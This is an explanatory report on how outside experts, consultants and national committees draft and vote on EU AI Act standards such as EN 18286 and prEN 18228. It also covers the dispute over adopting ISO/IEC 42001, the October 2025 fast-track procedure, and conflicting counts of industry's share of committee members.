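# How outside experts advise policymakers and standards bodies on frontier AI safety

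## What AI standards are and how outside experts come to shape them

Technical standards for artificial intelligence are documents that set out how to build, test or manage AI systems, usually in more detail than a law. Most come from private organisations and following them is usually voluntary, but governments rely on them to give companies a specific way of meeting the broad duties set by law. In an early essay urging AI safety researchers to join standards work, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual order in the United States: industry specialists settle on good practice, a private body turns some of it into a standard, and a law or regulation later refers to that standard. In the European Union the law tends to come first, and standards then supply the detail.

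Much of the text comes from people who work for neither the government nor the AI developer concerned. Some are academics or nonprofit staff, some are paid consultants, and many are volunteers. "AI standards consultant" is a convenient name for any outside expert, paid or unpaid, who helps write, review or advise on AI standards or rules. There is no licence or professional register for the role.

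### What "acceptable" leaves open

A phrase in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, shows why outside experts are needed. Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, or as safety parts of regulated products. The provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then assess what remains. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

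A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might find in testing that the software wrongly marks down 9% of qualified people who have taken a career break, then retrain it and get the figure down to 3%. Article 9 gives no number for deciding whether 3% is acceptable, and because "is judged" has no subject, the company cannot tell whose judgement counts. Another paragraph requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are fixed in advance and suited to the system's purpose, but the company has to choose them itself, so careful and careless companies could both claim to have complied.

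Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to standard setting under the Act, write that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, what mix of expertise the people judging it need, when to consult those affected, and how to estimate the risk that remains. It could also include a checklist of hazards that a competent practitioner should know about. For the ranking software, a standard might replace much of the company's guesswork with a required test on applicants with career breaks, a minimum sample size, a reviewer who knows employment practice, and a rule for deciding when the error rate is low enough.

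Standards in older fields can set numerical limits, such as a maximum lead content for food in parts per million, which a laboratory can check without anyone debating what "safe" means. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI standards will have such limits soon, because the Act covers so many kinds of system and nobody has decades of experience with them. They expect the standards to rely on expert judgement instead.

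The draft European standard on the subject bears them out so far. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), released for comment in May 2026 as prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It adds procedure, with clauses on a management policy for setting the criteria, staff competence, and separate processes for individual risks and overall risk, along with an annex on fundamental rights. It also ranks the ways of reducing risk: safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, reads Article 9 as containing no such ranking, but this is debatable because the article lists similar measures in the same order and reserves mitigation for risks "that cannot be eliminated".

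The company with the ranking software would therefore get a method for choosing its limit, but not the limit itself. It is unclear whether that will be enough. In response to an inquiry that the EU's Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the European Commission said it will assess finished AI standards against a checklist, which includes whether the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that lets each provider set its own threshold can pass that test only if the procedure is strict enough to keep providers from choosing whatever threshold suits them. A few words about evidence or consultation could determine whether the standard passes, and outside experts are among the people who draft and debate those words.

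### Who publishes a standard, and what gives it legal force

A standard, broadly, is an agreed set of rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standards body is a usually private organisation that publishes standards its participants have agreed on. ISO and IEC do this internationally. In Europe, the most important bodies for AI are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, wrote the risk management draft.

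National standards bodies each represent one country in European and international work and cast its vote. A national body decides the country's position on a draft in a mirror committee, where companies, public authorities and civil society groups can take seats, typically for a fee. For example, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German body's order page for prEN 18228, lists the national committee responsible for the draft and the JTC 21 working group that wrote it. It gives the public comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

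These bodies work by consensus, which requires general agreement and no sustained objection on an important point, but not unanimity. One drawback is that a working group may leave out very controversial material, as Pouget and colleagues note, so a standard can fail to address the hardest question the law raises.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity" only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because authorities must then show that the product falls short. A company may demonstrate compliance another way,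 but without the presumption.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be published and then take legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, it became a harmonised standard in force on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. Until then, following the standard gave a firm no legal presumption that it complied with the Act.

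Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, can meet their duties. Under Article 56 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the Act's AI Board and the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, assess whether a code covers those duties. The Commission may then approve the code, but providers that follow an approved code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

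### Why frontier models take a different route

Whether an AI system is "high-risk" depends on its purpose rather than its capability, so even a simple program that sorts job applications can qualify. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the AI Act's nearest category is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". A frontier model is not necessarily high-risk, but if someone builds it into a hiring tool, the rules for both categories apply.

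The duties for the most capable models also have gaps. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them with protocols that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Like "acceptable", "adequate" needs a more specific definition.

Timing explains much of the difference in who fills it in. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models late, while amending the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By the time the final law appeared in July 2024, JTC 21 had been working for three years, and the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models were due to apply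 from August 2025, which left little time for a new round of standards. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and a second one that August.

Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears. Providers who follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Frontier developers' duties are already in force, but by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed providers to the Code of Practice of July 2025. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late, and only one standard for these systems has been cited so far. If the Commission requests frontier standards, the request will go to the same European bodies,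 and the national committees will vote on the result.

Standards may also work less well at the frontier than elsewhere in the industry. Someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards replied to the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, warning that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading firms to others and have trouble changing what the leaders do. O'Keefe and colleagues were themselves worried about industry capture, because company employees fill so many of the seats. Both points strengthen the case for bringing in people from outside the leading firms, but also suggest that those people will find the work difficult.

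### Five ways into the work

An outside expert can reach the text by at least five routes, and they differ in money and in power.

| Route | Who pays | Who appoints | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid expert from a national body | No fee from the standards body; an employer may cover time and travel | The national standards body | Writes and comments; can help settle the country's vote |
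| Employee of a nonprofit or university | The employer, often out of grants | The employer, then a national body; some European groups send people directly | Writes and comments; influences a vote only through a national committee |
| Consultant with a client | The client | The client hires; a national body grants the seat | Writes or comments in committee, or advises the client from outside |
| Government contractor | The government | The government | Usually reviews, sometimes drafts; no vote |
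| Independent expert who leads drafting | Depends on the terms: a fee, a university salary or nothing | The public authority that runs the process | Writes, and weighs other people's comments; no vote on final approval |

National bodies vote on European standards, and nobody in the table votes in their own name. In January 2026, an early vote on EN 18286 went against the draft, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

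CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft for them, but an employer with an interest in the outcome may pay their salary, train fare and committee fee. The experts' code of conduct obliges them to work for the net benefit of the European community, which Pouget and colleagues take to mean setting aside, where necessary, the preferences of whoever covers those costs. Some experts also receive public money through StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts. Its page on EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence*, lists one of its fellows as a convenor, the person who chairs a drafting group.

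Nonprofit staff have privileged access to European standards work if they belong to an Annex III organisation, one of four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it gives the consumer body, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade union confederation €366,000, for all their standards work. The small-business body chairs the JTC 21 working group on risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Other groups, such as the children's rights charity 5Rights, also take part.

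Participants in a meeting may not be able to tell a consultant working for a client from a volunteer. JTC 21's online document platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but no other affiliation.

Government contractors mostly check text that others wrote. For some EU laws, the Commission hires harmonised standards assessment consultants to do this, though for the AI Act it chose its own staff. Commission grants can also pay for CEN and CENELEC to subcontract experts when a committee lacks a skill. Independent experts have much more control over the wording when they lead the drafting, as the outside chairs appointed by the AI Office did for the Code of Practice.

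### Four questions to ask of each case

Anyone in the table might go by the title "independent expert", so comparing cases takes narrower questions.

Who chose the experts? A national committee, a client and a public authority will look for different people.

Who paid them? The answer need not match the first one: ANEC picks its experts and EU grants help to fund them.

Attending committee meetings is a poor guide to how much someone can change a standard. Seven Commission officials sit on JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no power over the technical content. A volunteer on the drafting team, by contrast, can propose wording that companies will later have to follow.

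Several parties share the final say over a harmonised standard. National bodies adopt or reject the text, the Commission decides whether to cite it, and a member state or the European Parliament can still object after that.

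## How experts draft European AI standards

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is so far the only text to have completed the European procedure for AI Act standards. The procedure has six steps: the Commission requests a standard, a committee drafts it, national bodies and the public comment on the draft in an enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the result, and the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 took from May 2023 to October 2026 to complete them. An individual expert can have a great deal of influence during the drafting, some during the enquiry, and very little at any other step.

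### The request

The Commission's request lists the parts of a law that the standards should cover and sets a delivery date. The Commission refines the request in talks with the standards bodies and other interested groups, and representatives of the EU governments approve it. CEN and CENELEC then accept or reject it. Pouget and colleagues note that the two bodies usually accept, even when they doubt they can deliver on time. For the AI Act, the Commission released a first draft of the request in May 2022 and adopted the request a year later.

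An outside expert can try to influence the request while it is still a draft, most plausibly through an organisation that the Commission consults, but after that the scope is settled. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas, all for high-risk systems, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The request does not cover the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, though a member of JTC 21 who thinks the committee should be writing about them can say so in a meeting.

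JTC 21 first met in June 2021, almost two years before it had a request from the European Commission, so its experts spent a long time drafting standards for a law that was still changing. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that refers to the final Act and set a new deadline of the end of August, which CEN and CENELEC could hardly have been expected to meet. Even EN 18286, the quickest of the standards, did not reach its enquiry until that October.

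### Inside a working group

JTC 21 splits the drafting among working groups. Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", covers quality management and risk management. A national mirror committee can appoint a technical expert to one of these groups, and the expert can then propose text directly.

Suppose an expert wants the standards to cover the hiring software described earlier, which wrongly marks down people who have taken a career break. The expert can propose a paragraph requiring providers to test for this kind of error, present evidence that it happens, and defend the paragraph when someone from a software company says the testing costs too much. The expert can also object to wording that others propose. Because the group works by consensus, a stubborn and well-prepared objector can delay a clause for a long time. Someone else can delay the career-break paragraph in the same way,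 and the group may drop the subject to finish the draft.

Experts draft the standard, but the national bodies vote on it. An expert who loses an argument in the working group can ask the mirror committee to submit it as a national comment, perhaps backed by the threat of a "no" vote. Even if an expert persuades everyone in the working group, several countries may still object to the clause. People who sit on both the working group and a mirror committee have an advantage over staff of the Annex III organisations, who can join the drafting but have no vote.

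The code of conduct requires experts to put Europe's benefit first. An engineer from a Spanish software firm, for example, should give up a position that suits the firm or Spain if it would be bad for Europe overall. This seems hard to enforce, because most people can sincerely believe that what suits their employer also suits Europe. The rule probably does more to discourage openly partisan arguments than to change anyone's mind.

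Experts must also keep the drafts and discussions confidential. An academic on the committee cannot post a weak clause online for colleagues to improve, and a campaigner cannot show it to a journalist. The main sources for outsiders are a public dashboard of projects, which CEN and CENELEC update irregularly, and a newsletter from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (November 2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

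There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since people make concessions more easily when the press will not report the positions they abandon. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing who wrote what. The foreword of the enquiry draft of EN 18286 credits JTC 21 as a whole, so a reader cannot trace a clause to a volunteer, a consultant or a company. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on this general problem in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

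The lack of pay affects the pace of the work as well as its balance, because volunteers with little spare time may be excellent reviewers of a long draft but are unlikely to write one. When the Commission asked for views on the European standards system in 2023, some respondents thought it worked well, while others wanted more money for independent academics and other people from outside industry. Pouget and colleagues report two reasons for the second view: wider participation would make the outcome more legitimate, and the committee would have enough people to finish on time.

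The Commission's observers can say what they want from the standards, though they do not draft them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published a brief on the characteristics it expected the standards to have. The Commission also gives preliminary assessments of drafts as they develop, as it did in February 2025. Experts have good reason to give these comments more weight than other participants' opinions, because only the Commission can cite a finished standard.

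### The argument over ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission's power to withhold citation mattered most in the dispute over quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and responsibilities for making sure its products comply with the law. ISO and IEC had already published a standard that looked similar, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. Some participants in JTC 21 wanted to adopt it instead of writing a new text.

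Supporters of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 had good arguments. European standards bodies normally build on ISO and IEC work where they can, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement prevents countries from using standards to block trade. CEN can also adopt an international standard in full under the Vienna Agreement, its long-standing arrangement with ISO. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United States would rather run one management system than two, and an auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. The text was also finished, which must have appealed to a committee of volunteers with ten subjects to cover and a deadline in April 2025.

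The Commission objected that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The clearest difference is in how they define risk. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition, "effect of uncertainty", which an organisation applies to its own objectives and which can include positive effects. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

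For the hiring software, the two definitions can give opposite results. The company finds that its program still wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants with career breaks. Few of them will learn why they did not get an interview, none has sued, and the customers are happy. Measured against the company's objectives, this might be a small risk, and fixing it might even look like a larger risk if it delays a release. Under the Act's definition, the lost interviews are themselves the harm, whether or not they cost the company anything.

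The second mismatch is that ISO/IEC 42001 describes a well-run organisation, while the AI Act is a product safety law that requires each system to comply when the provider puts it on the market. A company could set sensible objectives, train its staff, audit itself every year and improve steadily, and still release a hiring tool that breaks the law. Good management makes that less likely, but a certificate for the organisation does not show that the tool complies.

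This contrast is not absolute, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and society. Under EU law, a European standards body can write its own standard, adopt an international one, or adapt one, so JTC 21 could have taken ISO/IEC 42001 and added European provisions. But those provisions would have had to redefine "risk", and rechecking every clause that uses the word would have used up much of the time saved by starting from a finished text.

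The September 2024 issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. For quality management, the committee wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286.

The dispute reportedly caused a delay of about a year. That is plausible, but it cannot explain why the whole programme ran late, because the disputed standard was the first to be finished. The risk management draft, which had no comparable ready-made text to fight over in public, came out for comment more than half a year later. A shortage of people, the number of topics and the late changes to the law must explain much of the delay.

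The new standard keeps some of the old one. In the enquiry draft, many of the basic definitions, such as "competence", "conformity" and "measurement", come straight from the text ISO uses in all its management standards. One annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another does the same for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so that a company already using either one can see what it can reuse.

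The draft changed the purpose by treating quality as compliance with all the duties that the AI Act places on providers. It has clauses on identifying those duties, monitoring a system after its release and reporting serious incidents, and it requires action on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its definition of an interested party includes the people a system affects and the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Specialists who wanted consultation got an annex describing how to consult such people, but the annex is "informative", which in a standard means guidance that nobody has to follow.

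Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 also made a gain in February 2025 when, according to DIN, Working Group 2 began a second project to adopt that international standard unchanged. The Estonian standards body's catalogue, EVS (2026), lists the result, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, as valid from April 2026 and does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), makes no technical changes to the 2023 text.

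Europe now has two AI management standards with the "EN" prefix, but only EN 18286 supports a legal presumption. The experts on JTC 21 were free to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and eventually did, but they could not make it count as compliance with the AI Act over the Commission's objection.

### Enquiry and formal vote

When a working group finishes a draft, the draft goes to an enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and cast a first vote. People without a seat can first read the text at this stage. Anyone with an interest can comment through their national body, which decides what to send on as the national position.

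The comments then go back to the experts in the working group, who work on the text again. Often one country wants a requirement made stricter and another wants it removed. The experts can look for a compromise or reject a comment outright, but a country whose comment is rejected may later vote against the standard. If the reaction is bad enough, the group may have to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry. An expert who has kept good relations with several mirror committees is valuable at this stage, because the group needs to find out which objections are serious enough to make a country vote against the standard.

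In the formal vote that normally follows, the national bodies accept or reject the revised text. Comments that accompany a "yes" should propose only minor edits, so by this stage it is too late for an expert to introduce a new idea. A "no" result can send the draft back for more work and another vote. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and their rules require members to give a European standard the status of a national standard without altering it, even if they voted against it.

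After the negative vote on EN 18286 in January 2026, the experts had to win over enough national bodies to reverse the result. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards, a distributor of CEN documents, and CEN-CENELEC announced that the standard had passed. Because of the confidentiality rules, outsiders cannot see how the experts won that support, including whether they improved the text, softened it or left things out. Anyone who buys the published standard could learn some of this by comparing it with the enquiry draft.

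### The shortcut of October 2025

Shortly before the enquiry on EN 18286 began, the governing technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and changed the procedure for the AI Act standards, aiming to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the changes an exceptional package of measures.

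Under one measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. The other measure lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry on its draft has a positive result.

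There were good reasons to move quickly at the time. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and according to May 2025 press reports of an internal JTC 21 timeline, most of the standards would arrive shortly after that date and cover only part of the law. Without standards, each company would have to decide for itself what "acceptable" risk means, which would probably hurt careful small firms more than large ones with legal departments. Further delay might also have taken the work away from the experts altogether, because Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to issue its own "common specifications" when standards are late. Someone who cares about consensus might well prefer a hurried committee text to a Commission document that no national committee votes on.

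Drafting by a small group can be legitimate, because large committees write badly and somebody has to produce a text for the others to criticise. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the Annex III organisations, that the measures are temporary, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

The objection to the package is that it weakened consensus at the two points where consensus matters most. In an ordinary working group, an expert can hold up a clause until somebody answers their objection. An expert who receives a finished draft for final comments has much less leverage, and anyone unhappy with the text has to do the work of changing it. Choosing people who are already active makes sense if the aim is to finish quickly, but when the work is unpaid, the most active experts tend to be those whose employers can afford to give them time for it.

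The treatment of comments is more troubling. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they save the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start preparing immediately after publication. A country can therefore support a draft, point out a serious gap, and see the standard published with the gap still there. If the Commission cites that first version, companies can rely on it while the second is being written, which could take years for AI standards. A national body that really wants a change now has a reason to vote "no" at the enquiry instead of "yes" with comments, so skipping the formal vote could lead to more of the rejections it was meant to avoid.

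The shortcut did not help EN 18286, because the January vote was negative and the standard still went through a formal vote. This gives critics some reassurance that national bodies can still stop a draft they dislike and are willing to do so.

The deadline that justified the rush has also moved. In November 2025, a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed amendments to its digital laws. ETUC wrote in the December issue of its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that it expected them to have no significant effect on JTC 21's work. The high-risk rules have been postponed, and the first of them now applies in December 2027, so the standards can miss the boards' target and still arrive before then. The case for publishing a draft without fixing the faults the enquiry found is therefore weaker than it was in October 2025, but it still has some force because companies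 need time to apply a standard before the law takes effect. Pouget and colleagues suggest about a year.

The pressure for speed will probably outlast the exceptional measures. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system, which would make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Small firms can rarely spare an employee for years of committee work, so whether those two aims are compatible depends heavily on money.

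### Publication, citation and the unfinished drafts

CEN and CENELEC publish a standard after a successful vote, usually for sale. Some people think it is wrong to charge for a document that explains how to comply with the law, and the dispute has reached the European Court of Justice. An outside researcher who wants to criticise a published standard may have to buy a copy first, and so may a job applicant who wants to know what the maker of the hiring software had to test.

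The Commission then compares the text with its request and with the Act. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements they are supposed to cover. Experts have no formal part in the Commission's decision and can affect it mainly through the care they took in writing that annex months or years earlier. The decision on EN 18286 came quickly, about three months after adoption, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

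EN 18286 is mainly a way of meeting Article 17, so the presumption that came with its citation is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's statement that "this standard changes everything" might suggest. The maker of the hiring software can use the standard to show that it has proper procedures. The company needs the other standards for a presumption that the software's remaining risks are acceptable, that its data are good enough or that a human can oversee it properly. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 even refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard for an account of fundamental rights, and that standard was still a working draft at the time.

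None of the others has reached the Official Journal. In October 2026, European Parliament Research described all of them as still in development. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, listed their titles in July 2026, and national editions show which drafts have gone out for comment. These include the Slovenian editions, both from July, of CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

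| Document | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June, cited on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment from May; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft with a July national edition; not cited |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft with a July national edition; not cited |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development; not cited |
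| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development; not cited |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | In force as a voluntary standard since April; no link to the AI Act |

Most of these standards now look likely to miss the target of the last quarter of 2026. The draft risk management standard gives the experts a second chance to settle the argument that divided them over ISO/IEC 42001, and its opening description reflects one side's position. According to DIN, the standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". If the national bodies approve the draft in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could use the shortcut to publish it unchanged and leave the comments for a later edition. If they do not, the working group will have to go through the comments one by one, as it did for EN 18286.

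## Who the experts represent: the dispute over disclosure in Europe

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list for JTC 21, so outsiders cannot look up who will review those comments or who employs the reviewers. This matters more under the AI Act than it did for toys, where a harmonised standard might set limits on flammability. An engineer from a toy company and one from a consumer group can probably agree on how to test whether a toy burns. Company and consumer representatives are less likely to agree on how many qualified applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject, and a reader of the standard might want to know which of them wrote that clause.

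Of two attempts to sort the experts by employer, one found that most worked for companies or consultancies, and the other found that most did not.

### A count from LinkedIn

The earlier figures come from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles. It then added people whom others had clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143 names.

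| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| None of these groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 78 people, or 55%. Companies alone are well short of half, so the finding of a corporate majority depends on counting consultants as industry. The report does not identify the other 29 people. Some may work for public authorities or the national standards bodies.

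The group acknowledges that its sample is incomplete. The Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the 143 names cover at most about 70% of them. The researchers could not confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

Corporate Europe Observatory's count may include too many consultants and too few officials. A freelance consultant has reason to put JTC 21 on LinkedIn, since a seat on the committee helps to sell advice about the standards, while a civil servant has little to gain from it. This makes it hard to accept the organisation's view that there is no reason to think some kinds of member are more likely than others to advertise their membership. Academics and campaigners like to publicise their work too, so it is unclear how far the overall result is off.

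The group is a campaigner with a stake in the answer, and it later filed the complaint described below. Its figures are still worth considering because it published its method. The subtitle of its report, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", overstates what the figures show. More than half of the company representatives it found work for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter of them, or about 13 people, work for American companies. They make up 9% of the whole sample, the same share as civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each. If a few very large firms dominate JTC 21, they must do it by some means other than the number of people they have on the committee.

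### The questionnaire

The campaigners presented their percentages to the European Commission before publishing them, and it accepted the main point. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a letter of 8 January, the Commission wrote that "industry still represents the majority of participants". It added that technical standards need industry's input and that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other product safety laws. These statements are consistent with a civil society share of 9%.

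In its February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The reply does not explain why this differs from the industry majority reported a year earlier.

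The whole difference could come from who is counted among the "independents". If all 29 people in the last row of the table work outside industry, the non-industry side has 65 of the campaigners' 143 people, seven short of the 72 needed for a majority. If seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, that side would have a majority with no change in the committee's membership. If all 24 did, its share would be 62%.

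This explanation has limits. The consultants include people from Deloitte and Ernst & Young, who would be unlikely to call themselves independents. Relabelling the consultants would also not be enough if most of the 29 work for industry. If all 29 did, the non-industry side would reach only 60 of the 143 people.

Small firms are hard to classify too. Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation that represents them, may have members that sell AI. Yet ETUC listed SBS under civil society in its account of JTC 21's November 2025 plenary. SBS may also have been counted as civil society in the questionnaire.

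The samples also differ. People who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, especially one from a task group chaired by a trade unionist. The LinkedIn search may have erred in the other direction. The Commission's reply gives no response rate, so it is impossible to say how large either effect is.

A change in membership over time seems a weaker explanation. Suppose JTC 21 had 200 members in January 2025 and 110 of them came from industry. For recruitment alone to reverse that majority, 21 people from outside industry would have had to join, and nobody from companies. EU grants bring in academics and nonprofit staff, but probably not that many in a few months.

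My best reading of the conflict would need only a few numbers to confirm or refute, and nobody has published them.

The results are on CEN-CENELEC's password-protected internal platform. The Commission says it holds no official statistics and that the platform's member list does not give members' employers, so its earlier statement about an industry majority cannot have come from a proper count.

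### Consultants and their clients

Consultants are hard to classify because their interests depend on who is paying them. One may attend at their own expense and be as independent as any academic, while another may be there for a cloud company. Other participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear only a consultant's name and country. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interest they represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and their clients for this work are unknown. Both firms had also reviewed other harmonised standards for the Commission.

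Insiders told the campaigners that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Where a company has an office, it can join the national standards body itself, for a fee that is small for a multinational. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which an expert defended a comment by a company colleague in another country's delegation.

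Knowing whom the experts work for could change a standard because working groups decide by consensus, and someone has to judge whether consensus exists. Suppose seven experts from seven countries object to a compulsory test of hiring software on applicants with career breaks. A convenor who takes this for a Europe-wide concern will probably drop the test, but one who knows that all seven work for the same software company can count their objections as one and ask what everyone else thinks. Participants in the working group therefore need to know about experts' employers and clients, even if the public is never told.

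The evidence that one company speaks through several delegations is thin. The campaigners interviewed just over ten people, several of them anonymously, and do not identify a clause that changed because of the practice. Secrecy makes better evidence hard to get, which is a reason to want disclosure but does not show that the practice is common. Coordinating across borders is also normal. ETUC does it for trade unions, though everyone in the meeting knows that ETUC is one organisation.

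CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rule is less of an obstacle to disclosure than the campaigners suggest. They quote the code of conduct as barring participants from revealing others' identity or affiliation. The European Commission's reply gives a longer version, which applies only when someone uses information that is missing from the official minutes and the person concerned has not consented. That wording does not stop consultants from naming their own clients, although a contract might.

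The Commission has two main answers to the complaint about industry's role. The first is that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is hard to dispute, because someone who has never run a hiring model for real customers would struggle to specify a workable test for one.

The Commission's second answer concerns the rules for its own expert groups, which the campaigners want as a model. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argues that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is correct, and it would exclude a three-person start-up as well as Microsoft. But the campaigners also asked for consultants to declare their interests and name their clients, which would exclude nobody. On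 disclosing who takes part and what they produce, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. That is a fair concern about drafts, since a free draft might reduce sales of the finished standard, but it is a much less convincing reason to withhold a list of clients.

### The committees behind the votes

National bodies cast the votes on a European standard, so the membership of their mirror committees may matter more than that of JTC 21. The evidence on these committees is also firmer, because a few national bodies publish their membership lists and researchers don't have to identify members through LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these lists.

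In France, industry holds more than half the seats on the AI committee, compared with 18% for academics and researchers and 4% for civil society. Over half of the British committee's 89 members come from industry, about a fifth are academics, and two represent civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry, and the list includes more branches of the multinational Philips than civil society organisations.

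The figures cover only three of 34 countries, and the report does not specify whether "industry" includes consultancies. Still, civil society's share in France and Britain is well below the 9% in the JTC 21 sample, so it is better represented among the experts who draft the text than on the national committees that decide how countries vote on it. One likely reason is that a European group can send an expert directly to JTC 21 but needs people on many national committees to influence the votes.

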